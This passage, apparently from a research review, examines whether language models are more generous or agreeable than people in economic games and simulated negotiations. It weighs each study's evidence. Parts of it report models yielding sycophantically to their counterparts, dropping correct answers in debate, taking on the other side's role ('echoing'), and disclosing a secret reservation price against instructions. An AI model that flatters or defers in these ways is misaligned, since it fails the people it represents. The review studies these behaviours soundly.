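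GPT-4 also overestimated generosity when the rules changed. In eight experiments, dictators could take money from the other player as well as give it. GPT-4 correctly predicted less giving than in the standard game, but it predicted that dictators would still give on balance, whereas they actually took money on balance. In six others, dictators chose between giving everything and giving nothing, and only the verb describing the choice varied. When the instructions used "boost", 5% of people chose the altruistic option, while GPT-4 predicted 36.8%. When they used "steal", 29% did, while GPT-4 predicted 55%.

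Some of these studies may have been in GPT-4's training data, so Capraro and colleagues separately checked those that had appeared online before 2021, and the bias remained. In the published version, *A publicly available benchmark for assessing large language models' ability*, Capraro, Di Paolo and Pizziol (2025) found the same optimism in GPT-4o. They suggest it could come from the training text or from training on human feedback, but they did not test a base model.

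This is the most direct evidence of prosocial bias in simulated people, because the task was to describe human behaviour rather than to play. But researchers usually simulate people by prompting a model to act as one person at a time, and a model's estimate for a crowd of 1,000 may not match the result of 1,000 separate simulations.

### Trust, repayment and repeated play

Results from the trust game are more mixed, because the game has two roles and can continue for several rounds. *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning* (Ou, Eikmans and colleagues, 2025) tested the public web versions of ChatGPT-4, Claude and Bard (Google's chatbot at the time) between November 2023 and January 2024. Both players began with 12 points, and the sender could pass on 0, 4, 8 or 12, which were tripled as usual.

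In the one-shot game, the chatbots sent about half of their points, as people did, but as receivers they returned 23–32% of the points they held, while people returned 17%. If a sender sends 8 points, the receiver holds 36. Returning 17% would leave the sender with about 10 points, fewer than if they had sent nothing, while returning 32% would leave them with between 15 and 16.

The pattern changed when the same two players met for six rounds. People became more trusting and sent over 60% in the first round, as did Claude, while ChatGPT-4 and Bard sent about 50%. As receivers in that round, people returned 34%, ChatGPT-4 returned 51%, and Bard and Claude returned 17–21%. A chatbot that was more generous than people in a single exchange could therefore be less generous than them at the start of a six-round game.

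The chatbots also responded much less than people did to how the other side behaved. When a receiver returned 10 percentage points more, human senders passed on about 14 points more in the next round, while chatbot senders showed no such reciprocity. This may be a more serious fault for simulating negotiation than a wrong average, because bargaining depends on each side reacting to the other.

The human benchmark is limited because it came from 82 women in an experiment on the effects of testosterone. Each web conversation contained several games that the chatbot played against itself, so the hundreds of results are not fully independent. Even so, the differences between models and roles are too large to support a general claim that assistants trust or repay more than people.

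Results from the repeated prisoner's dilemma are similarly inconsistent. *Nicer than humans* (2025) found that Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 cooperated more than people and were especially forgiving toward opponents who defected less than 30% of the time. Llama 3, however, was uncooperative and exploitative unless its opponent always cooperated, which the paper describes as closer to human behaviour. *Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2025) found that models did particularly well in games that reward self-interest, such as the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and worse in games that require coordination.

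### Reasoning models

Reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering, often cooperate much less than ordinary assistants. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* compared four pairs, each with one reasoning model and one ordinary model, and ran each game 100 times per model. In its version of the public goods game, a player contributes everything or nothing.

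| Without and with reasoning | Average gift as dictator | Cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma | Contributed to the pot |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 | 50% → 42% | 95% → 16% | 96% → 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash Thinking | 47% → 30% | 96% → 3% | 100% → 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 49% → 28% | 3% → 0% | 23% → 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended thinking off and on | 41% → 32% | 100% → 96% | 99% → 93% |

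In the prisoner's dilemma, three of the four reasoning models cooperated far less often than the students in Mei and colleagues' data, 45% of whom cooperated. In the dictator game, the gifts shrank but remained at or above the human average. The same model can therefore be less cooperative than people in one game and more generous than them in another.

Factors other than reasoning also affect cooperation, since DeepSeek-V3 hardly cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma even without it. The Claude comparison best isolates the effect of reasoning because it switches reasoning on and off within one model, and it shows little change in cooperation. Comparing o1 with GPT-4o cannot isolate this effect because the two models may differ in many other ways.

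In a further experiment that kept the model fixed, GPT-4o contributed to the pot 96% of the time when it answered directly, but only 33% of the time when it first worked through fifteen reasoning steps. GPT-4o had written the steps itself, and one sequence ended with advice to "ensure self-interest". Some of the decline may therefore come from the advice in the steps rather than from thinking longer.

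Selfish play also spread within groups. When two copies of GPT-4o and two of o1 played ten rounds together, GPT-4o began by cooperating 95% of the time, but the group's cooperation rate ended below 50%.

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven copies of a model at a time in a 15-round public goods game. Each round, players received 20 tokens to keep or contribute, and chose between a group whose members could pay to reward or punish one another and a group without that option. The reasoning models contributed between 5.4 and 12.6 tokens on average, and the ordinary models between 13.7 and 18.7. People in an earlier experiment with a similar design had contributed 18.3.

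Only one of the four ordinary models, Llama 3.3 70B, gave more than people did. People cooperate almost fully when they can be punished, so even a generous model can't give much more than they do. To enforce cooperation, people used about 1.7 punishments for every reward, while the ordinary models used at most 0.5. A reluctance to punish would fit an agreeable bias, even in models that contributed less than people.

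These results also complicate the idea that more reasoning means less cooperation. The average contribution of OpenAI's o3-mini rose from 9.3 tokens at the lowest level of reasoning effort to 11.1 at the middle level and 12.6 at the highest. Contributions at the highest level were sharply split, with about two-thirds large and nearly a third close to zero.

### The newest results

None of these studies tested a model released in 2026. The most recent model tested was GPT-5 mini, one of six that played the ultimatum game in *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?* (Araujo and Uhlig, 2026). GPT-5 mini offered 7.5% of the total on average, much less than people do, while a Llama model with 3 billion parameters offered 67.9%. The other four averaged between 23% and 62%.

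The offers depended heavily on who was supposed to be playing. When the larger Llama model, with 70 billion parameters, played for itself against another AI over $10, it offered nearly all of it. When it advised one person on what to offer another, it suggested about 25%. The advisory setting is closer to a simulated negotiation between people, but offers there still varied widely among the six models. With $10 at stake, Araujo and Uhlig's estimates imply offers of almost nothing from Google's Gemma, about 3% from GPT-5 mini, 53% from a DeepSeek model and 83% from the smaller Llama model.

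Four models offered less on average as the sum rose from $10 to $10,000, while GPT-5 mini's offers hardly changed and Gemma offered more. Araujo and Uhlig suggest that training on human feedback may make some models too polite, but their experiment did not include matched base models. An assistant that gives too much would mislead a researcher, and so would GPT-5 mini, which offers too little. People often refuse offers below 20%, so a simulation with GPT-5 mini as proposer and realistic responders would produce too many impasses.

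## Concessions in multi-round bargaining

The dictator and ultimatum games each involve a single offer. Most real bargaining takes several rounds, in which a party can refuse a poor offer, wait for a better one, or improve its own. A negotiator may offer the other side better terms to get a deal accepted, out of generosity, or because it has misjudged what the deal is worth, and the offers can look the same in all three cases. A miscalculation isn't evidence of prosocial or agreeable bias, although it can distort a simulation just as badly.

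### Trading coloured chips

*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared people and language models in a new trading game. Three players each start with ten chips of every colour, and a game has two, three or four colours. A green chip is worth 50 cents to everyone. The software gives each player a private value between 10 cents and $1 for each other colour.

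Players take turns proposing trades, three times each. A proposer offers some chips of one colour for some chips of another, and the other two players privately accept or refuse. If both accept, one is picked at random to make the trade. Everyone can see how many chips each player holds and what has happened so far. A player's score is the increase in the value of their own chips.

The 216 human participants played in groups of three, and each group played two games. Participants were paid $4 plus their gain from one of the two games, for an average of $12.24. The researchers then replayed all 144 games without people, from the same starting positions, filling every seat with GPT-4o, then Gemini 1.5 Pro, then a program they called a Bayesian agent.

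The Bayesian agent considers every set of values the other players might have. It proposes the trade with the highest expected gain, assuming that others accept any trade that profits them. After each response, it rules out the values that are inconsistent with that response. Its results show how well a purely self-interested player can do.

Qian and colleagues compared each group's total gain with the largest total that someone who knew all the values could have arranged without making any player worse off. The table below shows the results for the three-colour game. For refused proposals, the last column gives what the proposer would have gained.

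| | Share of best possible total | Chips offered per chip requested, accepted trades | The same, refused trades | Proposer's gain, accepted trades | The same, refused trades |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 59% | 1.04 | 0.84 | $1.21 | $1.83 |
| GPT-4o | 62% | 1.77 | 0.92 | $0.44 | $0.35 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 42% | 1.39 | 1.08 | $0.33 | $0.53 |
| Bayesian agent | 80% | 0.94 | 0.78 | $3.17 | $3.39 |

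The totals for people and GPT-4o did not differ significantly. A more elaborate prompt, which made the model generate three trades and choose the best, raised GPT-4o's share only to 64%.

People and GPT-4o made similar total gains but bargained differently. People proposed trades that were close to one-for-one, and other people refused them fairly often. GPT-4o tended to offer more chips than it asked for, and other copies of GPT-4o usually accepted. Because it agreed quickly, GPT-4o often gave up chips early and then lacked them when a better trade came along. A researcher who looked only at total gains would have concluded that GPT-4o was a good substitute for people.

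### One trade in numbers

GPT-4o's median accepted trade offered 1.6 chips for each chip requested. Suppose a proposer offers eight red chips for five green ones, which is the same ratio, and both players value green chips at 50 cents. If the proposer values red chips at 30 cents, they give up $2.40 and receive $2.50, a gain of 10 cents. If the responder values red chips at 70 cents, they give up $2.50 and receive $5.60, a gain of $3.10.

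Each player would have gained $1 from a one-for-one trade of five red chips for five green ones. The total would have been $2 instead of $3.20, because fewer red chips would have reached the player who values them more. GPT-4o's groups could therefore match people's totals even though their proposers kept little for themselves.

The number of chips is a poor measure of generosity by itself. Offering eight cheap chips for five valuable ones can be a sensible trade. If the proposer had valued red chips at 10 cents, the same offer would have earned them $1.70.

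The lopsided offer might still make sense if it greatly reduced the risk of refusal. The responder gains from eight-for-five if a red chip is worth more than 31.25 cents to them, and from five-for-five if it is worth more than 50 cents. With two possible responders and values spread evenly between 10 cents and $1, at least one would profit from the lopsided trade 94% of the time and from the even trade 80% of the time. If responders accept any profitable trade, the expected gains are:

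- eight for five: 0.94 × $0.10 = about 9 cents
- five for five: 0.80 × $1.00 = about 80 cents

The lopsided offer makes acceptance slightly more likely but gives up most of the proposer's profit. If only the gains from that turn mattered, a careful proposer would not make this offer just to avoid refusal.

### Generosity or miscalculation

Many of the models' proposals would have lost the proposer money. In the two-colour game, at least half of Gemini's accepted proposals cost the proposer 10 cents or more. These proposals violated the prompt's instructions, which were to make as much money as possible and never propose a trade that lost money. Poor arithmetic is the simpler explanation, although a strong agreeable bias could also override an instruction.

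The comparison of proposals is also uneven, because the design made arithmetic harder for the models. When people drafted a proposal, their screens showed what their chips would be worth if someone accepted it. The models had to work this out themselves. As responders, however, they were told exactly how much accepting would change their wealth.

Random mistakes can make accepted trades look generous. If a proposer aims for a fair trade but misjudges it by $1, equally often in each direction, responders accept the mistakes that favour them and refuse the others. GPT-4o's results partly fit this pattern, since it offered 1.77 chips per chip requested in accepted trades but only 0.92 in refused ones. The gap was much smaller for people.

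Averaging ratios adds a further distortion. A trade of five chips for one has a ratio of 5, and the reverse has a ratio of 0.2, so an even mixture of the two averages 2.6. The medians avoid this problem and still differ. GPT-4o offered 1.6 chips per chip requested in its accepted trades, and people offered 1.

Mistakes do not fully explain GPT-4o's proposals. A self-interested proposer who made random errors would sometimes demand too much, so its refused proposals would have been lucrative if accepted. GPT-4o would have gained only 35 cents on average from its refused proposals, compared with $1.83 for people. It rarely asked for much, which could reflect caution, agreeableness, or a tendency to propose small trades.

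GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro both date from 2024, and newer models behaved differently. Qian and colleagues also tested o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which they describe as smaller models. Both struggled to propose valid trades, and about 90% of their proposals exchanged one chip for another. These trades rarely lost money, but they rarely earned much. So not every post-trained model gives away extra chips, although a model that only swaps single chips is hardly a realistic bargainer.

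Qian and colleagues suggest three causes for the concessions. Developers may have trained the models on cooperative conversations in which avoiding friction earns a reward. The models may also lean toward cautious, passive responses, especially when they get no feedback on their results during the task. Finally, they may have learned to avoid unequal outcomes and to make generous offers to reach agreement quickly. This last explanation fits the data least well, because many trades were unequal at the proposer's expense. However, a proposer that cannot see the other players' values might not detect how unequal a trade is.

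The experiment tested none of these explanations. Showing the models the gain from each draft proposal, as the human participants were shown, would help to separate mistakes from deliberate concessions. Testing the first explanation would also require a base model, but Qian and colleagues used only post-trained models. Eilam Shapira and colleagues did compare base and post-trained models, but as predictors of human choices in bargaining.

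The models' high acceptance rate is weak evidence of agreeable bias, because the models received more generous offers than people did. They also had exact information about how much each offer would earn them, and a selfish responder would have accepted many of those offers too.

### Selling a house

Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Rationalis?*, simulated a house sale that people had negotiated in an earlier experiment. Both parties know the asking price of $240,000 and the recent prices of similar houses. The seller's reservation value is $225,000 and the buyer's is $235,000, so they have $10,000 to divide. Four small OpenAI models each played both sides in 100 negotiations.

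When the parties could talk freely, the median prices divided the $10,000 as follows:

| | Median price | Buyer's gain | Seller's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | $230,000 | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | $225,000 | $10,000 | $0 |
| GPT-4o mini | $225,000 | $10,000 | $0 |
| o4-mini | $226,300 | $8,700 | $1,300 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | $228,500 | $6,500 | $3,500 |

All four models agreed on prices that favoured the buyer, leaving their sellers with less than human sellers got. The prices were almost the same when the parties could exchange only numbers. The models' negotiations lasted between 5.0 and 6.2 turns on average, compared with 5.6 for people, so the models did not rush to agree.

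These results do not show that the models are agreeable in general. The same model also played the buyer, who paid the lowest price any seller could accept. The buyers focused on $225,000, the best price they could hope for, although Shah and colleagues interpret this focus as a failure to assert value. Sellers played by three of the models often revealed their lowest price early in the conversation, despite instructions not to. That could come from a tendency to be open and helpful, or from not understanding why the price should stay secret.

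Self-play can also hide an agreeable bias. If buyer and seller both concede too easily, their concessions can cancel out and leave the price near the middle, where two tough negotiators could also end up. A better test would pair the model with an opponent whose behaviour is fixed, first as buyer and then as seller.

Shah and colleagues also studied when each side conceded. They fitted an S-shaped curve to each party's offers:

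offer at turn x = d + b × tanh(ax − c)

The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1. In this formula, d is the centre of the party's offers, b is half the total distance they move, a is how quickly they move and c determines when. From the curve, the researchers calculated a rigidity index:

rigidity = 1 − 1.32 / (|a| × T)

Here T is the number of turns, and 1.32/|a| is the length of the period in which the offers change fastest. If a party makes most of its concessions within 1.5 of 6 turns, its rigidity is 0.75. High rigidity means that a party concedes in a short burst and moves little before or after it.

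Human sellers scored 0.72 on the index and human buyers 0.64. GPT-4o mini scored slightly higher than human sellers, at 0.74, but was one of the two models that sold at the lowest possible price. The index measures the timing of concessions and reflects little of their size, so a seller who quickly drops to $225,000 and then refuses to move would count as rigid.

The opposite problem affects GPT-4.1 mini as buyer, which scored only 0.01. Shah and colleagues interpret this as excessive compliance, but the model's offers centred on $225,000 and it bought at $225,000, so it can hardly have conceded anything. Both nearly constant offers and steady concessions can produce a low score. The curve also has four parameters, which is a lot to estimate from five or six turns.

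The study describes d as the opening offer in one place and as the centre of the offers in another. Among people who could talk freely, the median d was $230,500 for buyers and $229,500 for sellers. These numbers make more sense as centres, because buyers would not normally open above the seller's own first price.

Changing the prompt could reverse which side did better. In further simulations, Shah and colleagues gave one or both parties a strong or weak alternative to the deal, along with low or high time pressure. When the prompt included details about the house, GPT-4.1 nano sold for $235,000 in most scenarios, leaving the buyer no gain from the deal. GPT-4.1 mini sold for between $230,000 and $233,800, up from $225,000 in the original version. Without those details, GPT-4.1 mini again sold for $225,000 in every scenario.

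The seller's bargaining strength mostly did not affect the price. GPT-4.1 nano, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4o mini each reached the same price whether the seller was strong or weak, and o4-mini reached a lower price for a strong seller ($226,300) than for a weak one ($235,000). A general tendency to give way should shift prices in a consistent direction. These results look more like sensitivity to the prompt combined with poor reasoning about leverage.

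### Which side a model favours

Ríos, Manrique and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Rationality*, tested larger and more recent models, including Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1. In one of their three bargaining games, a seller with a cost of 40 negotiates with a buyer willing to pay 60. Each model played 120 times in each role, against every model in the study, including itself.

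Claude was the second-best seller but a weak buyer. Gemini 2.5 Pro tended to do better than its opponents in both roles, and GPT-4.1 mini did poorly in both. A model's behaviour in one role can therefore predict its behaviour in the other poorly. The study had no human participants, so it cannot show whether any of the models conceded more than people do.

The opening price explained much of the outcome. Ríos and colleagues ran 100 more games in which each model played itself, with the seller's cost varying between 20 and 40 and the buyer's limit between 60 and 80. The correlation between the first proposal and the final price was about 0.78 for Claude and 0.91 for Gemini. Sellers with quite different costs often opened with the same round number, especially 50.

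A simulated seller that makes the same concessions whatever its cost can look generous in one negotiation and greedy in another. Suppose the buyer would pay up to 70 and the price ends at 50. A seller with a cost of 20 gains 30 of the 50 available, or 60%. A seller with a cost of 40 gains 10 of the 30 available, or 33%. The seller behaved the same way both times, so neither share measures how much weight it gives to the buyer's gain. Researchers who want to measure generosity therefore need to vary the reservation values.

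*Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) also found that opening prices heavily influenced final agreements. Its simulated negotiators bargained over several features of a deal, so each side could trade what it valued little for what it valued a lot. The models interpreted information about the other side's preferences early and accurately, but having it did not reliably get them better deals. They often offered what the other side wanted without getting something valuable in return, and sellers were more accommodating than buyers.

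These concessions did not come from misunderstanding what the other side wanted. The informed side often got less in return for its concessions than the uninformed side did, so knowing the other party's wishes may even have encouraged the model to satisfy them. That would fit an agreeable bias, but also a model that understands each preference separately and cannot combine them into a plan. When the models had to state what they wanted in exchange before each offer, individual offers looked more strategic, but the final agreements were no more efficient.

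### Losses, delay and the supply chain

Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, provide the clearest evidence that some concessions are mistakes. They ran 9,840 negotiations between models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A buyer and a seller bargained over the number of units and the total payment, and only the buyer knew how strong demand was likely to be.

Liang and Xu's benchmark was a theoretical equilibrium in which each side bargains as well as it can given its beliefs and revises those beliefs sensibly after each offer. They chose it because they wanted to know whether a firm could trust a model to negotiate on its behalf. A model that departs from this equilibrium may therefore still bargain as people do.

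The weakest group of models agreed to contracts that lost money for one party in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with 0.6% for the middle group and zero for the most capable. These contracts look much more like calculation errors than a result of agreeableness. Developers also train the most capable models to be helpful assistants, so if agreeableness were the main cause, those models should have accepted some losing contracts too.

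More capable models still differed in how they divided the profit. When models negotiated with copies of themselves, the buyer received an average of 40% of the profit with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's Qwen. When Qwen's most capable model sold to leading models from the other companies, it kept 27%.

This second kind of concession is harder to explain as bad arithmetic. Researchers running a simulation could also easily miss it, because every deal looks acceptable to both sides. Generosity could explain it, but so could the model's role in the bargaining. When Qwen played itself, it did much better as a buyer than as a seller.

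Unlike the models in the house sale, these models responded strongly to bargaining power. Each side's patience, which both were told in the prompt, accounted for 90% of the variation in the division of gains that the experiment's design could explain. The contrast with the house sale could be because the models in this study were generally newer and larger, or because the prompt stated patience as a number.

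The models agreed in 98.9% of the negotiations, but this is not strong evidence of agreeable bias, because people also agreed at high rates and with little delay in experiments that Liang and Xu cite. The models took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in the equilibrium, and lost 21–34% of the possible gains to delay. A model that accepted the first tolerable offer would have finished much sooner.

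Leading models nearly always close a deal in *TERMS Bench*, a test of price negotiation with hidden information, but they differ in how much of the gain they win. Competent bargainers should agree at a high rate when a profitable deal exists. A high rate may indicate bias when people in the same position fail more often, or when the model agrees even though no deal could suit both sides. Some simulated multi-party talks never reach agreement.

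### Newer comparisons with people

In *Talking terms*, Kirshner, Pan and Wu had language models negotiate as suppliers and retailers in a supply chain and compared their results with those of people in an earlier study. The models generally bargained like people, using simple rules of thumb, but were more inclined to reach agreement. This agreeable bias made the supply chain more efficient and potentially made the division of profit more unequal.

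A simulation can be too agreeable without being too fair. The models' readiness to agree also depended on what they believed was at stake. When the researchers deceived models into overestimating their costs, the supplier could get a better deal at the retailer's expense.

GPT-5.4 is the most recent model to bargain directly with people in this kind of research. In *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?*, Fu, Hanaki and Wang (2026) recruited 78 participants at the University of Osaka for an alternating-offers game with up to three stages. The players divide 100 points, and the first player makes the opening and final offers. Each new stage multiplies the value of the first player's points by 0.6 and the second player's by 0.4.

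The selfish solution comes from working backwards:

1. In the final stage, the first player could claim nearly all 100 points, which would be worth 100 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 36.
2. In the second stage, the second player must therefore offer 60, because 60 × 0.6 = 36. The second player keeps 40 points, worth 40 × 0.4 = 16.
3. In the first stage, the first player needs to offer only 16.

GPT-5.4 opened with an offer of 40 in 253 of 260 games. This was close to the average opening offer of 41.7 when people played each other, and far above the selfish solution. Human opening offers varied much more, and 27 of 130 were exactly 50.

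GPT-5.4 accepted about 82% of the human offers that gave it less than half, while people accepted 85% of such offers from each other. People offered the model somewhat less than they offered each other, but a strongly agreeable model should still have accepted more.

The largest difference was in the counteroffers. After refusing an opening offer, GPT-5.4 offered the other player 58 or 59 points on average, depending on the version of the experiment. People offered 27 points to other people and 19 to the model in the version where only their own earnings counted. The model's counteroffers were almost exactly what the selfish solution requires, although Fu and colleagues describe the model as apparently more generous than people. A researcher who compared its counteroffers only with human ones could easily mistake self-interested offers for generous ones.

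GPT-5.4 was not consistently selfish either. A selfish player who expects to make a counteroffer of 60 should accept any opening offer above 16, yet the model refused many offers worth more to it than its own counteroffer would have been. If it refuses 30 points and then offers the other player 60, it keeps 40, which delay reduces to 16, so it gives up 14 points. People also often reject low offers even when doing so leaves them worse off, usually because the offers seem unfair. The model may be reacting to unfairness in the same way, may have learned to refuse low offers from accounts of similar experiments, or may not have planned its counteroffer before refusing.

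GPT-5.4's counteroffers probably made agreement easier. When people played each other, 11 of the 15 games in which the opening offer failed ended without agreement. When people played the model and only their own earnings counted, 5 of 38 such games did. The numbers are small, and every game had a person on at least one side. But a simulation with GPT-5.4 on both sides could produce too few impasses even if the model were not especially generous, because it makes the kind of counteroffer that a calculating opponent would accept.

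## Giving way to the other speaker in conversation

Most negotiations are largely talk, in which the parties argue, flatter and complain as well as name prices. A model that has learned to agree with its users may also give way to an opponent who talks to it.

### The opponent in the user's place

A chat model receives a conversation as a series of messages, labelled as the user's or as its own earlier replies. To simulate Ben bargaining with Anna, a researcher usually describes Ben in the system prompt and sends Anna's words as user messages. If a model also plays Anna, its copy of the conversation has the labels reversed. Each model then receives its opponent's words as messages from the user, whom it is normally meant to help, so training that rewards deference to users could make both models defer.

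Each reply also influences later ones, because the model reads the whole conversation again before every turn. Suppose Ben politely calls $490 a reasonable starting point. When he later has to name a price, an offer of $410 fits less well with that remark. His politeness could therefore lead him to offer more, even if Anna never argued for a higher price.

Some simulations use a different format. The prompts in *Reproducibility Study of Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* (2025) put the history of the talks in a single message and tell the model that it is its turn to speak, so the opponent's words appear as quoted text instead of user messages. If models defer because the opponent is in the user role, they should concede less when they read the same offers in this format.

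Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025), in *Echoing*, found that models often abandon their role in a conversation and talk or decide like their counterpart. They ran more than 2,500 conversations, mostly between a customer and a seller of hotel rooms, cars or industrial supplies, and used another model to detect this "echoing". In one conversation, a customer's agent began proposing packages as if it worked for the hotel, and the hotel's agent accepted one. The rate of echoing ranged from 5% to 70% depending on the model and setting. The detector agreed with human reviewers on 91% of a sample of 150 conversations.

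The researchers looked for echoing only in the conversations that ended in a deal, which were about 93% of the total. Someone who checked only whether the parties had agreed would have missed the echoing.

Echoing usually appeared after seven or more turns. This fits the idea that earlier replies influence later ones, although a longer conversation also has more opportunities for a mistake. Reasoning made little difference to the average rate, which was 32.8% with it and 37.7% without it. Telling the customer's agent that it represented only the customer's interests reduced echoing but did not eliminate it.

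Shekkizhar and colleagues suggest that training for conversations with people may cause these failures. But the post-trained Llama 3.1 models echoed only about 10% of the time, so such training does not always have this effect. Customers also echoed more than sellers did, whereas simple deference to the other speaker should have affected both roles about equally. The models may instead have returned to the service role they usually play, which makes them poor simulations of customers but is different from deferring to the other speaker.

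### Warm words, changed opinions and changed offers

Suppose Anna says that her bicycle is worth $490 because she has just replaced the gears. Ben could give way to her in several senses:

- He could use warm wording, by thanking her for explaining and praising the gears.
- He could change his stated opinion, by saying that she is right and the bicycle is worth $490.
- He could change his binding offer, by raising it from $420 to $450 or accepting her price.

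Only the change in Ben's offer is a concession. He could admit that the bicycle is worth $490 and still refuse to pay more than $430, because he can't afford more or doesn't need new gears. Researchers usually measure sycophancy by the stated opinion.

Experiments can separate the effect of a chatbot's tone from the effect of its agreement with the user. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) gave several versions of a chatbot the same instructions on tone and style, but one version supported the user's views, one stayed neutral and, in some of the studies, another challenged them. A bargaining experiment could keep the tone constant and vary the offers, or do the reverse.

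Changing an offer and accepting one are also separate behaviours. *When Does Personality Composition Matter for Multi-Agent LLM Teams?* (2026) recorded both in bargaining between models. GPT-4o agents with a disagreeable personality moved away from their opening offer in 90% of runs, almost as often as agents with no assigned personality (95%), but accepted a deal in only 1%. Grok-3 never reached a deal under any of the instructions, but its disagreeable agents changed their offers in 56% of runs instead of 94%. Counting only deals would have shown no effect of personality on Grok-3.

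### Do agents agree more than their own opinions warrant?

In *Are LLM Agents Behaviorally Coherent?*, Mooney, Woldense and colleagues (2025) tested whether agents' survey opinions predict how much they agree in conversation. They gave each agent an age, sex, region, neighbourhood type and education level. They also gave some agents a mild or strong reason to take one side.

The experiment had three stages:

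1. Each agent rated a statement such as "Coca-Cola is better than Pepsi" from 1 (absolute disagreement) to 5 (absolute agreement). This number was its preference. There were nine statements, on subjects from soft drinks to immigration.
2. The agent answered nine yes-or-no questions about how easily other people influence it. The number of "yes" answers was its openness.
3. Two agents discussed the statement for up to five turns each. A separate model, Qwen3-32B, read up to three of each agent's latest remarks and scored their agreement from 1 to 5. The analysis used the final score.

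The main results come from Gemma 3 12B, a fairly small model from Google. Pairs of agents with identical preferences averaged 3.76 on agreement, and pairs at opposite ends of the preference scale averaged 1.90. Agents agreed less when their preferences differed more, as we would expect of people.

Mooney and colleagues nevertheless conclude that agents drift toward agreement. When both agents in an opposed pair had strong instructions to take a side, they scored 0.20 points higher on a five-point agreement scale than other opposed pairs, although firmer views should have lowered their score. Among opposed pairs, the least open agents also agreed the most. But opposed agents still averaged around 2, which means they mostly disagreed, so the drift is small.

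The openness score is also unreliable for the most stubborn agents, which are the ones in the surprising result. Two of its nine questions ask whether the agent is comfortable disagreeing with others and whether it stands firm on well-researched decisions. A "yes" to either suggests that the agent is less open, but the scoring method the paper describes counts it as more open.

### Why shared dislikes produced less agreement

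The largest anomaly in the study concerns pairs of agents with the same opinion. Pairs who both strongly agreed with a statement scored 4.8 on average, while pairs who both strongly disagreed scored 2.6. Mooney and colleagues cite balance theory from social psychology, which holds that a shared dislike unites people at least as much as a shared liking. They conclude that the agents' behaviour does not follow from their opinions. None of the nine models they tested passed this test.

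The published conversations suggest a simpler explanation, that the scoring model treated disagreement with the statement as disagreement between the speakers. In one example, both agents prefer autumn to spring. One says "Fall's the best", and the other replies "Absolutely not" before complaining about how muddy spring is. The second agent is answering the opening question, whether spring is better than fall, but the scoring model gave them 2 out of 5 throughout. Two agents who both opposed immigration ended with a score of 1.

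In another example, both agents disagreed that beaches are better than mountains and said they liked mountains, and they ended with a score of 5. These are individual conversations, so they do not show how much of the 2.2-point gap comes from scoring. Reversing the statements would help measure that. If the question were whether fall is better than spring, the same two agents would share a liking, and their score should rise if the original wording had lowered it.

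One of the examples looks like an agent giving way. A man from the western United States strongly agreed in his survey that beaches are better. After his partner praised the mountains, he said that he liked both but that mountains were more his thing. He might have deferred to his partner, or his survey answer might have been close to arbitrary, since his prompt gave him no view on the subject. Researchers could separate the two explanations by surveying some agents before and after a conversation and others twice with no conversation in between.

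The study also had no human conversations to compare with the simulated ones, and it took its standard for human behavior from theories of how people discuss and persuade. Its agents ran on models with 0.6 to 12 billion parameters. It measured only stated opinions, and the agents had nothing to lose by agreeing.

### Debates between models

In multi-agent debate, several models answer the same question and can revise their answers after reading one another's. A model that abandons a correct answer for a wrong one has clearly yielded too much. *Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (2025) found that sycophancy between models caused debates to end in agreement too early, and that the debating models were less accurate than models working alone.

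Sycophancy may be only part of the explanation. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) tried to counteract it by telling models that they would be rewarded for correct answers, but they switched from right answers to wrong ones just as often. The models may have been unable to tell which argument was better, in which case a reward for being right would not help. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) adds that earlier experiments did not separate the effect of what other models wrote from the effect of the prompt's structure. A model may change its answer simply because the prompt asks it to reconsider.

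Debate is also an imperfect guide to bargaining. A debater who finds another argument convincing should adopt it, because the question has a correct answer and everyone wants to find it. Ben has no such reason to adopt Anna's price. A model could give up its answers easily in debate and still bargain hard when instructed to pay as little as possible.

### Instructions to cooperate

Some simulated bargainers agree because their prompts instruct them to. The cooperative prompts in *Reproducibility Study of Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* instruct each party to accommodate the others' preferences and empathise with their concerns. They also include the statement that "it is very important for you that you all reach an agreement", provided that the party gets its minimum score. A high rate of agreement under such a prompt would be weak evidence about the model's own tendencies.

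*Explicit Cooperation Shapes Human-Like Multi-Agent LLM Negotiation* (Jiang and Akçakır, 2025) compares negotiations between models with and without explicit instructions to cooperate. The role-plays specified what each party could fall back on if the talks failed. Without the instructions, the models' success rate was 50–80% lower than when they had them, and 50–60% lower than the rates past studies reported for people. Giving the models an agreeable personality made only a marginal difference.

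This is evidence against a general agreeable bias, since a model that readily gives way should not need to be told to cooperate. If the percentages are relative and people succeed 80% of the time, for example, the uninstructed models would have succeeded only 32–40% of the time. A researcher using those models would have greatly overestimated how hard such disputes are to settle.

The result deserves caution, however, because Jiang and Akçakır published it as a one-page abstract that does not name the models or define success. The human figures also come from other studies, and differences in the parties' alternatives could explain part of the gap.

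### The negotiation competition

For *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro and colleagues (2025) held a competition in which people from around the world wrote prompts for negotiating agents. Every agent ran on GPT-4o mini and faced every other agent. They bargained over the price of a chair, the terms of a rental and a job offer in more than 180,000 negotiations.

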